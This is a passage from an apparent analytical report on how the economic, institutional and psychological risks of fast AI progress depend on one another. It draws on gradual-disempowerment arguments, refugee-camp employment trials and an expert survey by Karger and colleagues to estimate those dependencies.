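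Retraining faces a related problem, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. People and firms stop paying for skills that they expect AI to acquire. A government can fund a two-year accountancy course, but it will struggle to fill the places if school-leavers expect AI to replace accountants. Because this effect depends on how fast people expect AI to advance, it can do damage years before the technology arrives, or even if it never does.

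Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, but disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and rioters smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may be better at organising than earlier generations, because many are highly skilled professionals.

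These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will succeed. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Historians also tend to write about the cases in which somebody resisted, so we can't tell from a list of revolts how often disruption passes without one. Workers' anger is only a first step towards an effective policy, and a forecaster needs to estimate the probability that a legislature passes one and an agency carries it out in time.

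The reaction also depends on what the public believes. Jedlička points out that when companies lay people off, whether people blame AI matters more than whether AI was the real cause. A slow takeoff with highly visible layoffs could therefore produce more legislation than a fast one inside a few laboratories. The relationship between speed and government action may also change direction. Moderately rapid change could frighten governments into acting, while extremely rapid change could be over before they finish debating it. A single correlation would average these two effects and might come out near zero, so a forecaster who expects this pattern should use at least three levels of speed.

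Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to process information for governments around the clock and put new regulations into effect almost instantly, which would raise institutional capacity just when it is needed. They see this as part of the danger, since officials would be handing decisions over to machines.

The running example measures institutions by the share of legal deadlines that federal agencies miss. If disruption leads Congress to pass ten new laws full of deadlines, agencies may miss a larger share of their deadlines even though they get more done than before. To avoid recording such a reform as a failure, the forecaster can choose a list of duties in advance and track only those.

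### Institutional capacity as a common cause

Institutions can also affect how fast AI advances. A government that can inspect laboratories and enforce licences can slow AI development, and is probably also better at taxing profits and paying benefits. Jedlička contrasts the European Union, which has stricter AI laws and a strong tradition of social security, with the United States, which has relied on voluntary risk management. If differences like these influence both the speed of AI development and who gets the income, institutional capacity is a common cause of both.

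Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that institutions are strong. Fast takeoff and concentrated income each have a 15% chance if institutions are strong and a 45% chance if they are weak, and neither affects the other. Each then has an overall probability of 30%. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.45², or about 11%, compared with 9% if they were independent.

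In this example, a forecaster who learns that takeoff is fast should raise her probability of concentrated income from 30% to 37.5%, because a fast takeoff is evidence of weak institutions. But speed itself has no effect on incomes. If a shortage of chips prevented a fast takeoff, the probability of concentrated income would still be 30%. Someone who mistook the increase for an effect of speed would wrongly expect the shortage to help workers.

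The sign of this dependence is uncertain, because capable governments may want faster AI. Jedlička describes how American research spending and tax relief helped build the industry that produced today's AI, and how the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI research. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 45% with strong institutions and 15% with weak ones, and strong institutions still make concentrated income less likely. The probability of both a fast takeoff and concentrated income then falls to just under 7%, and learning that takeoff is fast lowers the probability of concentrated income to 22.5%.

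Speed probably also affects incomes directly. To separate this effect from that of institutions, the forecaster can estimate the probability of concentrated income given a fast takeoff twice, once for strong institutions and once for weak ones. To estimate what a fast takeoff would *cause*, she averages the two probabilities using the original 50–50 odds. If she has *observed* a fast takeoff and wants to predict incomes, she uses the revised odds, which in the first example are 25% strong and 75% weak.

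### Wealth, taxes and political influence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which helps them earn more. Governments may also lose interest in citizens whose work they no longer need. States have long depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal.

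The economist Anton Korinek warns of a similar vicious cycle in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER summary of his research, in which inequality erodes democracy and weaker democracy increases inequality. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists social and political stability among eight challenges that AI poses for economic policy. He also co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, so a forecaster who cites all three sources is relying heavily on one economist.

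The tax mechanism would probably take effect slowly. Under the invented tax rates used earlier, 30% on pay and 15% on profits, a government gets three quarters of its revenue from pay when the labour share is 60%. If the labour share falls to 50%, the threshold for concentrated income in the running example, pay still provides two thirds of revenue. Pay provides less than half only when the labour share is below a third. In 2040, income could therefore be highly concentrated while the government still needed workers for most of its revenue. Lobbying can begin much sooner, once companies have profits to spend on it.

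Governments might also become less responsive without becoming less capable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that relies on AI and has less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, but gives its citizens little real say. Such a state would meet its deadlines, because the comparison with rentier states concerns a government's willingness to serve people, and the running example measures its ability to do so. A forecaster who accepts the comparison should lower the probability that a capable government will redistribute income, but the comparison gives her no reason to expect more missed deadlines.

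In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, while acknowledging that the rentier states supply some. For forecasting purposes the complaint is fair, because the argument gives the direction of an effect but no basis for estimating its size. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett observed that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people think this was bad. His point is about whether disempowerment would be harmful, so it gives forecasters no reason to think disempowerment less likely.

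Jedlička expects politics to divide over AI. People whose jobs and investments depend on the AI industry would defend it, and people who had lost work or autonomy would organise against it. He thinks redistribution or protected roles could prevent the second group from forming. Redistribution might therefore reduce the conflict, but it would remove some of the pressure for further reform.

Redistribution could also weaken the link between wealth and political power, but the two policies that Growiec and colleagues favour, a basic income and universal capital ownership, would affect it differently. A basic income lasts only while the government keeps taxing to fund it, so wealthy owners can lobby against it every year. If everyone owns some capital, people receive the income directly and may gain some of the influence that comes with ownership, though a government could still take the capital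 away.

Neither policy helps much across borders. Korinek notes in the NBER summary that governments can compensate losers at home, but no effective mechanism exists for compensating whole countries that lose out. Both policies also need a capable and willing government before the wealthy become too powerful.

### Giving the variables dates

If inequality weakens institutions and weak institutions allow more inequality, each is both a cause and an effect of the other. Forecasters often represent causes with a *causal network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a conditional probability table for each variable. The arrows can't form a circle, because the forecaster would need to know each variable before she could work out the other. She can avoid this by splitting each variable by date. Income concentration in 2030 can affect how well agencies perform from 2031 to 2035, and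 their performance can affect income concentration in 2040, so all the arrows point forward in time.

Here is a version with invented numbers:

- Income is concentrated in 2030 with a probability of 10%.
- Institutions fail in 2031–35 with a probability of 70% if income was concentrated in 2030, and 20% if it was not.
- Income is concentrated in 2040 with a probability of 60% if institutions failed in 2031–35, and 20% if they did not.

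The probability that institutions fail is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25%, and the probability that income is concentrated in 2040 is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%, as in the running example. The probability for 2040 is 48% if income is already concentrated in 2030 and 28% if it isn't. Early concentration therefore adds 20 percentage points, which is its 50-point effect on institutional failure multiplied by the 40-point effect of institutional failure on later concentration.

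Without dates, a forecaster can easily count the same information more than once. She might raise her probability of inequality because institutions look weak, lower her opinion of institutions because inequality looks likely, and then raise her probability of inequality again. Every round after the first reuses the same information. In the dated version she uses each link once, and the effect of early inequality shrinks with each link, so the feedback doesn't have to grow without limit.

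Early inequality would have a more lasting effect if wealth also persisted on its own. The forecaster can represent this with a direct arrow from 2030 to 2040. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". In a dated network, this means that once people have lost enough influence, the probability that they still lack it in the next period is close to 100%.

The network can also show what redistribution would do. Suppose a policy in place by 2030 spreads wealth so widely that a low labour share no longer harms institutions. The 70% in the second line becomes 20%, and the probability of concentrated income in 2040 is 28% whether or not income was already concentrated in 2030. That is only two points below the original 30%, because early concentration was unlikely. If it does occur, though, the policy reduces the later risk from 48% to 28%. These figures leave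 out the policy's direct effect on incomes, because benefits and shared ownership don't count towards the labour share.

Dates also separate the institutions that might slow AI before takeoff from those that have to cope with its effects afterwards. But five-year periods are too long for a takeoff that lasts less than two years. Companies could displace workers, make enormous profits and defeat the political response within a single period. Shorter periods solve this problem but add more probabilities to estimate.

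### Losing income and losing work

For most people, a job provides both income and the main use of their time. People can lose one without the other, though forecasts often treat the two losses as one event. In the extreme Anthropic scenario with fully flexible wages, for instance, cognitive workers take a large pay cut but nearly all of them keep working. Anyone forecasting people's sense of meaning needs to know which loss matters more.

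*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared paid work with cash payments among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who can't legally take formal jobs there. The researchers randomly divided 745 people from 149 blocks of three camps into three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group recorded their neighbours' activities four times a day. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute survey each week, and the control group received 50 taka for the survey.

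Work improved an index of seven standardised measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, by roughly 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Cash improved it by only 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Hussam and colleagues note that this agrees with reviews of other studies of cash transfers and mental health.

Life satisfaction was an exception, rising significantly in both groups. The other measures suggest that money can't replace a job, but a forecaster who used life satisfaction as a stand-in for meaning might conclude the opposite. Men ranked their own value to their families higher with work and lower with cash, whereas women ranked theirs higher with both. Hussam and colleagues suggest that receiving a "handout" was hard on men because their community expects them to be breadwinners.

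The benefit seems to come from working, not merely from having the status of a worker. Wellbeing was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each additional day since a participant had last worked. At the end of the eight weeks, about 70% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and about 55% were willing even if they had to give up 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings at the start.

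A larger trial in the same camps, described in IGC's *Impact of employment on wellbeing*, complicates this result. It randomly assigned 2,513 married couples to paid part-time work, unconditional cash, the same work without pay, or nothing. The trial lasted six weeks, and one spouse in each couple took part. Paid work raised wellbeing by 0.11 standard deviations for men and 0.08 for women, on an index that included purposefulness. Men gained significantly more from paid work than from cash. Women's estimated gain from paid work was four times their gain from cash, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unpaid work produced no psychological benefit.

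*The Household at Work* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024) reports on the same 2,513 households, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. Its team also overlaps with the first experiment's team, so the trials are less independent than two studies by unconnected teams in different countries would be.

Participants who worked without pay had no income from the project, and those who received cash had no work. Neither trial therefore tested the combination of guaranteed income and unpaid activities that many people imagine for an automated economy. People with a secure income might enjoy volunteering more than penniless refugees do. But people might feel useful only when somebody is willing to pay them.

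Korinek and the economist Juelfs argue, as Korinek outlines in the NBER summary, that governments have no special reason to preserve jobs if the meaning of work benefits only the worker, since people who value work enough can carry on for low or zero wages. Governments may have a reason if work also benefits others, for example through social ties and political stability, or if people underestimate what it does for them. Even then, Korinek thinks other institutions might eventually provide the same benefits more efficiently.

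The refugees' willingness to work for no pay suggests that people recognise the benefits of work. Wives' wellbeing improved when their husbands worked, which looks like a benefit to others, but it also improved when their husbands received cash. The result for unpaid work is a bigger problem for the argument, because if work without pay brings no psychological benefit, continuing to work unpaid would not preserve what people lose with their jobs.

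### From refugee camps to a society with little work

Hussam and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and warn against applying the results to other settings. Their participants had fled ethnic cleansing, and 78% screened positive for depression. They had little money and few ways to spend their time. People in a rich automated economy would have far more to do, although many would also have built their identities around long careers. The researchers also tested the effect of being offered a part-time job for two months, which is very different from losing a profession permanently.

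Jobs were also scarce in the camps. Only 11% of the participants in the first experiment had worked in the previous month, so having a job may have made them feel fortunate or important. If hardly anyone worked, being without a job might carry less shame, and the loss of meaning would be smaller than the experiment suggests. Hussam and colleagues also discuss Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression of the 1930s. One woman there longed to return to the factory and said, "It's not only for the money". She evidently missed work even though her neighbours were unemployed too, but she had also lost her wages.

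Attitudes to work can change quickly. Hussam, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, found that couples in the camps preferred the husband to work rather than the wife. Six weeks of employment for women moved both spouses' preferences substantially towards women working, and the change lasted more than a year. It isn't known whether people could come to think as easily that nobody needs a job.

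A rough calculation shows what the first experiment would imply for the running example. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 60% of adults have jobs, that 70% say their life has a purpose, and that their answers depend on an underlying score with a bell-shaped distribution. If everyone loses their job but keeps their income, former workers' scores fall by 0.15 standard deviations, the difference between the effects of work and cash in the experiment. The share of former workers who report a purpose then falls from 70% to about 65%, and the share of all adults who do falls by about three points.

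In the running example, meaning counts as lost only if the share falls by ten points, which would require an effect on former workers about three times the estimate. That estimate comes from an eight-week job in a refugee camp, so an error that large is quite possible. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat the loss of meaning as nearly certain in a world without jobs.

### Effects on meaning that bypass work

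Fast AI progress could also disturb people's sense of meaning while they still have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will speed up cultural change, leaving societies less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, endorses the related concern that cultures will no longer have to keep people economically productive if AI makes human labour obsolete. Jedlička adds that many people already feel threatened because AI seems to have abilities they regarded as uniquely human.

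AI might also give people new sources of meaning. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, even though their cultures are marginal within modern states. People could likewise find plenty of meaning in cultural activities that have little influence on the rest of the world.

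Governments affect people's sense of meaning when they create jobs, protect certain roles for people or support alternatives to work. They could also damage it by making citizens feel powerless. In the first camp experiment, work increased people's sense of control over their lives, but nobody gained or lost political rights, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of disempowerment. People's sense of meaning might also affect institutions. Those who feel useless may withdraw from politics, which would reduce the pressure on governments, or join a movement against AI, which would increase it.

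A forecaster who adds any of these direct effects should first subtract the part that comes through unemployment. If she estimates that a fast takeoff raises the probability of a loss of meaning by 15 percentage points, and 10 of those points come through unemployment, the direct effect is the remaining 5.

### The six pairs of variables

In the table, a positive sign means that two of the running example's risks tend to occur together. For speed and institutions, for example, those risks are fast takeoff and failing institutions. The signs and evidence ratings are judgements about the United States up to 2040.

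| Pair | Likely sign | Main mechanism | Main counter-mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and distribution | Positive | AI takes over workers' tasks and owners of capital receive the income | AI mostly assists people, or firms adopt it slowly | Moderate: detailed models, but uncertain inputs |
| Speed and institutions | Probably positive | AI outruns legislation and retraining, while strong institutions can slow it | Disruption provokes reform, and capable governments may speed AI up | Weak: argument and historical analogy |
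| Speed and meaning | Probably positive | People lose jobs and familiar customs faster than they can adapt | Attitudes to work change and people find new activities | Weak: no direct test |
| Distribution and institutions | Positive | Wealth buys influence, and governments depend less on workers | Redistribution and organised opposition | Weak to moderate: rentier states are a real but imperfect parallel |
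| Distribution and meaning | Positive, but small if people keep their jobs | Falling demand for labour removes work as well as pay | Wages fall while employment survives | Moderate that work matters beyond income, weak on the size of the effect |
| Institutions and meaning | Probably positive | Governments fail to provide jobs or alternatives, and citizens feel powerless | People find purpose outside work and politics | Very weak: mostly argument |

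## Estimating dependence from surveys and historical data

The signs of these six links are easier to judge than their strengths, which a forecaster can estimate from expert surveys or historical data. The most detailed expert survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which Karger and colleagues asked how the American economy would develop at different paces of AI progress. It provides useful evidence on the link between progress and distribution, but little or none on the other five.

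### Who took part and what they forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took them eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region. But people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may see the subject differently from those who aren't, and reweighting can't correct for that.

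Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
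- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave a probability of 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. The scenarios describe the pace of AI progress, not takeoff speed.

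The scenarios also describe what AI systems can do, not how widely they are used. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay their use. A forecast for the rapid scenario therefore already includes the respondent's guess about how institutions would react. Someone who takes the survey's figure for the effect of rapid progress on wealth, then adds more because rapid progress would overwhelm governments, double-counts the part of the effect that comes through institutions.

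For each main outcome, respondents gave one forecast without any condition and one for each scenario. This makes it possible to check their answers, because an unconditional forecast should be an average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' median forecasts for the labour share in 2050 were 52% with slow progress, 50% with moderate progress and 45% with rapid progress:

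0.386 × 52 + 0.474 × 50 + 0.140 × 45 = 50.1

Their unconditional forecast was 50%, which fits almost perfectly. A small mismatch would not have been an error, because an unconditional median need not equal the weighted average of the conditional medians. But it can't lie outside their range, so a respondent who gave those three figures and then forecast 55% overall would have contradicted herself.

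Karger and colleagues checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to one and that their conditional forecasts were compatible with their unconditional ones. They asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them. If someone didn't, the researchers removed only the forecasts that failed certain checks. These revisions and removals changed the group results only slightly.

### What economists expect by 2050

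The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. Life satisfaction is on the Cantril ladder.

| | Latest figure | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth share of richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Life satisfaction | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55% |
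| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Economists expect faster progress to make wealth more concentrated and the typical household richer. Even with rapid progress, the median economist forecasts that the labour share will fall by about three and a half percentage points by 2030, compared with almost fifteen in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

Comparing the last two columns understates the effect of rapid progress, because the unconditional forecast already includes a 14% chance of it. If the labour share is 45% with rapid progress and 50% on average, it must be (50 − 0.14 × 45) / 0.86 = 50.8% without it. The gap is 5.8 points instead of 5. This treats medians as means, which is good enough for a rough estimate.

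The midpoint between the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a labour share of 48.5% in 2040 if AI advances rapidly. That is a fall of seven percentage points, less than the ten that counts as concentrated income in the running example. The median economist therefore doesn't expect concentrated income by 2040, even with rapid progress.

To turn this into a probability, the forecaster must add her own estimate of the uncertainty. With a bell-shaped distribution and an invented standard deviation of six points, the probability of concentrated income is about 31% with rapid progress and 11% without it. With a standard deviation of four points, the figures are 23% and 3%. The smaller standard deviation makes concentrated income less likely in both cases but makes the ratio between the two probabilities much larger.

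The groups disagree about the strength of the dependence. Superforecasters expected the richest 10% to hold 74.5% of wealth in 2050 unconditionally and 75% with rapid AI progress, so in their forecasts wealth concentration is almost independent of AI progress. The AI experts forecast a labour share of 40% with rapid progress, five percentage points below the economists' forecast.

These conditional forecasts don't isolate AI's effect. Karger and colleagues subtract the economists' forecast of labour force participation under rapid progress from their forecast under slow progress, and attribute the difference of 4.2 points, or about 10 million workers, to AI. They caution that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. A forecaster can use the 4.2 points to update on news of rapid progress, but part of the difference may reflect causes that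 affect both AI progress and participation, such as weak regulation.

### How much of the uncertainty AI progress explains

Whether a gap of five points is large depends on how uncertain the outcome is anyway. The usual measure of uncertainty is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenario averages

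The first part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the forecaster learned which scenario had happened. The second part is the uncertainty that learning this would remove, on average.

For some outcomes, respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles as well as medians, both assuming the rapid scenario and without assuming any scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They then calculated the mean and variance this combined scenario would need for each person's answers to be consistent. For 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, the required variance was negative, which is impossible, so the team dropped those forecasts and pooled the rest.

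Differences between the scenarios account for 6.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of the richest 10%'s wealth share in 2030, and 1.9% of the variance in their forecasts for 2050. One likely reason for the drop is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and two decades of rapid progress could still follow a slow start.

The square root of this fraction is called the *correlation ratio*. It measures how strongly an outcome depends on a categorical variable, and it runs from 0 to 1. Here it is √0.061 = 0.25 for 2030 and √0.019 = 0.14 for 2050. With only two categories, the correlation ratio equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. The correlation here is positive, since economists expect wealth to be more concentrated if progress is rapid.

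These correlations look weak, but that is partly because economists think rapid progress is unlikely. With two scenarios, the variance of the scenario averages is

p(1 − p) × d²

where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the gap between the two averages. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 14% it is only 0.12. The published figures for 2030 imply that rapid progress raises the wealth share of the richest 10% by about 2.7 points. The next table keeps that gap and the variance within scenarios fixed, and changes only the probability of rapid progress.

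| Probability of rapid progress | Variance between scenarios | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 14% | 6% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 12% | 0.34 |

The effect of rapid progress is the same in every row. Even an effect of one standard deviation of the uncertainty within scenarios would account for only 11% of the variance if rapid progress had a 14% probability. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 50% chance should therefore use the gap of 2.7 points to recalculate the correlation with her own probability, rather than copy the correlation of 0.25.

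Opinions about that probability can also change quickly. In February 2026, economists on a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their forecasts of economic outcomes were similar to the main survey's.

The survey supports two different estimates of the dependence for 2050. The variance figures imply that rapid progress raises the top wealth share by about 2.6 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. The median forecasts imply a gap of 5.8 points, between 80% with rapid progress and about 74.2% without it, which would raise the correlation to about 0.3. Dropping the inconsistent forecasts and using means instead of medians may explain part of the difference. Pooling may explain more of it, because people who think rapid progress is likely carry more weight in the pooled forecast for the rapid scenario.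 Until someone resolves this, a range from 0.14 to 0.3 would be safer than either figure alone.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points in a model from Epoch AI. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy but disagree about how soon it will arrive.

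Some of the forecasts in the list fit this view. A 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh assumes that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years, and finds growth of about 18% a year. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. But he gets this figure by multiplying the 20% of tasks that AI could help with by the 23% of those that firms could profitably automate, so it depends on economics as well as on what AI can do. Aghion and Bunel's median growth estimate from the same formula is 0.68 percentage points, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. A list of published forecasts can't show how much of the disagreement is about AI and how much is about economics, because each forecaster makes their own assumptions about both.

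Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about economics from disagreement about AI because their respondents all considered the same scenarios. Two people disagree about economics if they give different forecasts for the same scenario, and about AI if they give the scenarios different probabilities. The table splits the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 in this way.

| Source of variance | Top 10% wealth share | GDP growth |
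|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 13.8% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economics is far larger than disagreement about AI, which contradicts Cunningham. Both are small compared with the uncertainty individual economists have about the outcome even when they know the scenario.

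The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in this result. Each scenario combines abilities as different as writing software and repairing plumbing, so two respondents may have imagined different AI systems when given the same scenario. Someone who pictured AI barely reaching the rapid scenario would also expect smaller effects than someone who pictured it going far beyond. The method would then record a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The paper argues that this had little influence, because the respondents' written explanations suggest that most of those who departed from the scenarios did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. It also says that the sample may not include people with the most extreme beliefs about AI.

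In the formula for the variance between scenarios, disagreement about AI contributes d² multiplied by the variance of the probabilities that people give to rapid progress. Half of the economists gave a probability between 6.7% and 20%, so that variance was very small. If half the economists had said 10% and the other half 90%, with everything else unchanged, the share of the variance in the wealth forecasts due to disagreement about AI would have risen to about 8%, still below the 13% due to disagreement about economics.

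But people with more extreme beliefs about AI may also expect larger effects from it. For example, if AI progress is rapid, the AI experts forecast 5.3% growth in 2050, while the economists forecast 3.5%. Adding such people to the sample would increase both d and the variance of the probabilities. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public debate as a whole even if he is wrong about academic economists.

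The answer also depends on whether adoption is grouped with economics or with AI progress. Cunningham treats the speed at which firms adopt AI as an economic question, as do Karger and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides the debate about AI and jobs into two core disputes, one of which covers both the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption. Much of what Karger and colleagues call disagreement about economics would fall within that dispute.

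A forecaster who shares the economists' view of AI would learn little from refining her probability of rapid progress, and more from refining her probability of concentrated income *given* rapid progress.

### Correlation across people and dependence within one person's beliefs

Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability also tended to forecast slightly higher growth and lower labour force participation. This correlation across economists may differ completely from the dependence any one of them believes in, as an example with invented numbers shows.

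Anna gives rapid progress a 60% chance. She puts the probability of concentrated income at 30% if rapid progress happens and 10% if it doesn't. Ben gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and puts the probability of concentrated income at 70% if it happens and 50% if it doesn't. Both believe that rapid progress makes concentrated income 20 percentage points more likely. Yet Anna's overall probability of concentrated income is 22% and Ben's is 52%, so across the two of them, the correlation between expecting rapid progress and expecting concentrated income is negative.

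Averaging their joint probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In the average, concentrated income has a probability of 36% with rapid progress and 38% without it. The 20-point difference that both of them believe in disappears, because most of the probability of rapid progress comes from Anna and most of the probability of no rapid progress comes from Ben. Calculating the difference for each person first and then averaging the differences preserves it.

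If pessimists give high probabilities to every risk and optimists give low ones, the probabilities for different risks will be positively correlated across people, even if each person considers the risks independent.

### What the survey can't show

The survey links each outcome to AI progress but not to the other outcomes. Respondents didn't forecast how life satisfaction would change if wealth became unusually concentrated, or how growth would change if many people left the labour force.

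If AI progress were the only reason for two outcomes to move together, their correlation would be the product of their correlation ratios. For growth and the top wealth share in 2030, this is 0.23 × 0.25, or about 0.06. That figure leaves out stock-market booms, recessions and tax policy, which could also move both outcomes within any scenario. Without information about those causes, the published variances are consistent with any correlation from about −0.9 to almost 1.

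Other forecasts offer even less information about such links. Of the 14 in Cunningham's list, eight don't discuss the labour share.

The survey has no measure of institutional capacity. Respondents assessed six policies, including retraining, a universal basic income and a job guarantee, but Karger and colleagues told them to ignore the political conditions under which each might pass. This makes the policies easier to compare but leaves out the link between disruption and government action, which a joint forecast needs. In written comments, some respondents predicted that rapid progress would make redistribution more likely, while several economists doubted that help for workers could keep pace with automation. These comments fit the opposing mechanisms in the previous section but don't show which is stronger.

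One survey result shows how the value of a policy might depend on the speed of AI progress. Economists expected support for retraining to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point in their unconditional forecast, and by a full point if progress was rapid. Failing to deliver retraining would therefore do more harm if AI advanced quickly. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey, economists gave the policy only a 10% chance of being adopted.

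The survey also doesn't measure meaning. The economists' forecasts of life satisfaction hardly change with AI progress, and the superforecasters predicted 7.0 for 2050 in every scenario. Life satisfaction can rise with cash alone, as it did in the first refugee-camp experiment, so people in a richer economy could lose much of their sense of purpose without any change in these forecasts.

### Asking about dependence directly

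A forecaster can fill these gaps by asking experts, or herself, about two variables at once. For yes-or-no events, the simplest method is to ask for a conditional probability and then check it against the reverse conditional. Suppose an expert gives fast takeoff a 20% chance, concentrated income a 40% chance, and concentrated income a 70% chance if takeoff is fast. The probability of both is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so her probability of fast takeoff given concentrated income should be 14/40, or 35%. If she answers 60%, that implies a 24% chance of both, which is more than the 20% she gave fast takeoff alone, so she has to change at least one of her answers.

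For quantities such as the labour share, an interviewer can ask for *conditional quantiles*. The expert first gives a full range for each quantity. The interviewer then asks her to suppose that the fall in the labour share is at her 90th percentile, and to give a new median for the proportion of deadlines that agencies miss. If the new median matches the old one, this answer gives no sign of dependence. The further it moves towards the top of her original range, the stronger the dependence.

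Another method is to ask for the probability that both quantities will be above their medians. This is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. When the joint distribution is bell-shaped, the probability is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The table converts answers to both kinds of question into correlations under that assumption.

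| Correlation | New median of one quantity when the other is at its 90th percentile | Chance that both are above their medians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 25% |
| 0.25 | 63rd percentile | 29% |
| 0.5 | 74th percentile | 33% |
| 0.75 | 83rd percentile | 38% |
| 1 | 90th percentile | 50% |

The second method needs care because, as the last column shows, an expert who says 33% instead of 29% doubles the implied correlation, and few people can judge probabilities that finely. Conditional quantiles spread the answers out more, but they require the expert to imagine a specific surprise and think through its consequences. It makes sense to use both methods and go back to the expert if the two methods give very different correlations.

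Neither conversion is reliable for extreme outcomes. Inequality and government performance might be nearly unrelated in ordinary years but worsen together in a crisis. An interviewer who cares about crises should ask for the probability that both quantities are in their worst tenth. That probability is 1% if they are independent and can't exceed 10%.

Correlations among several variables must also be consistent with one another. If speed has a correlation of 0.9 with inequality, and inequality has the same correlation with institutional failure, then speed and institutional failure must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An expert who considers each pair separately can easily give a lower number. Four variables make six pairs, so the forecaster should check all six correlations together before using any of them.

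The wording of the question also matters. "Suppose you learn that takeoff was fast" allows for anything that might have made it fast, including weak regulation. "Suppose a technical breakthrough makes takeoff fast" asks about the effect of speed alone. Experts who interpret a question differently will give different numbers even if they agree about the world.

### Learning from the past

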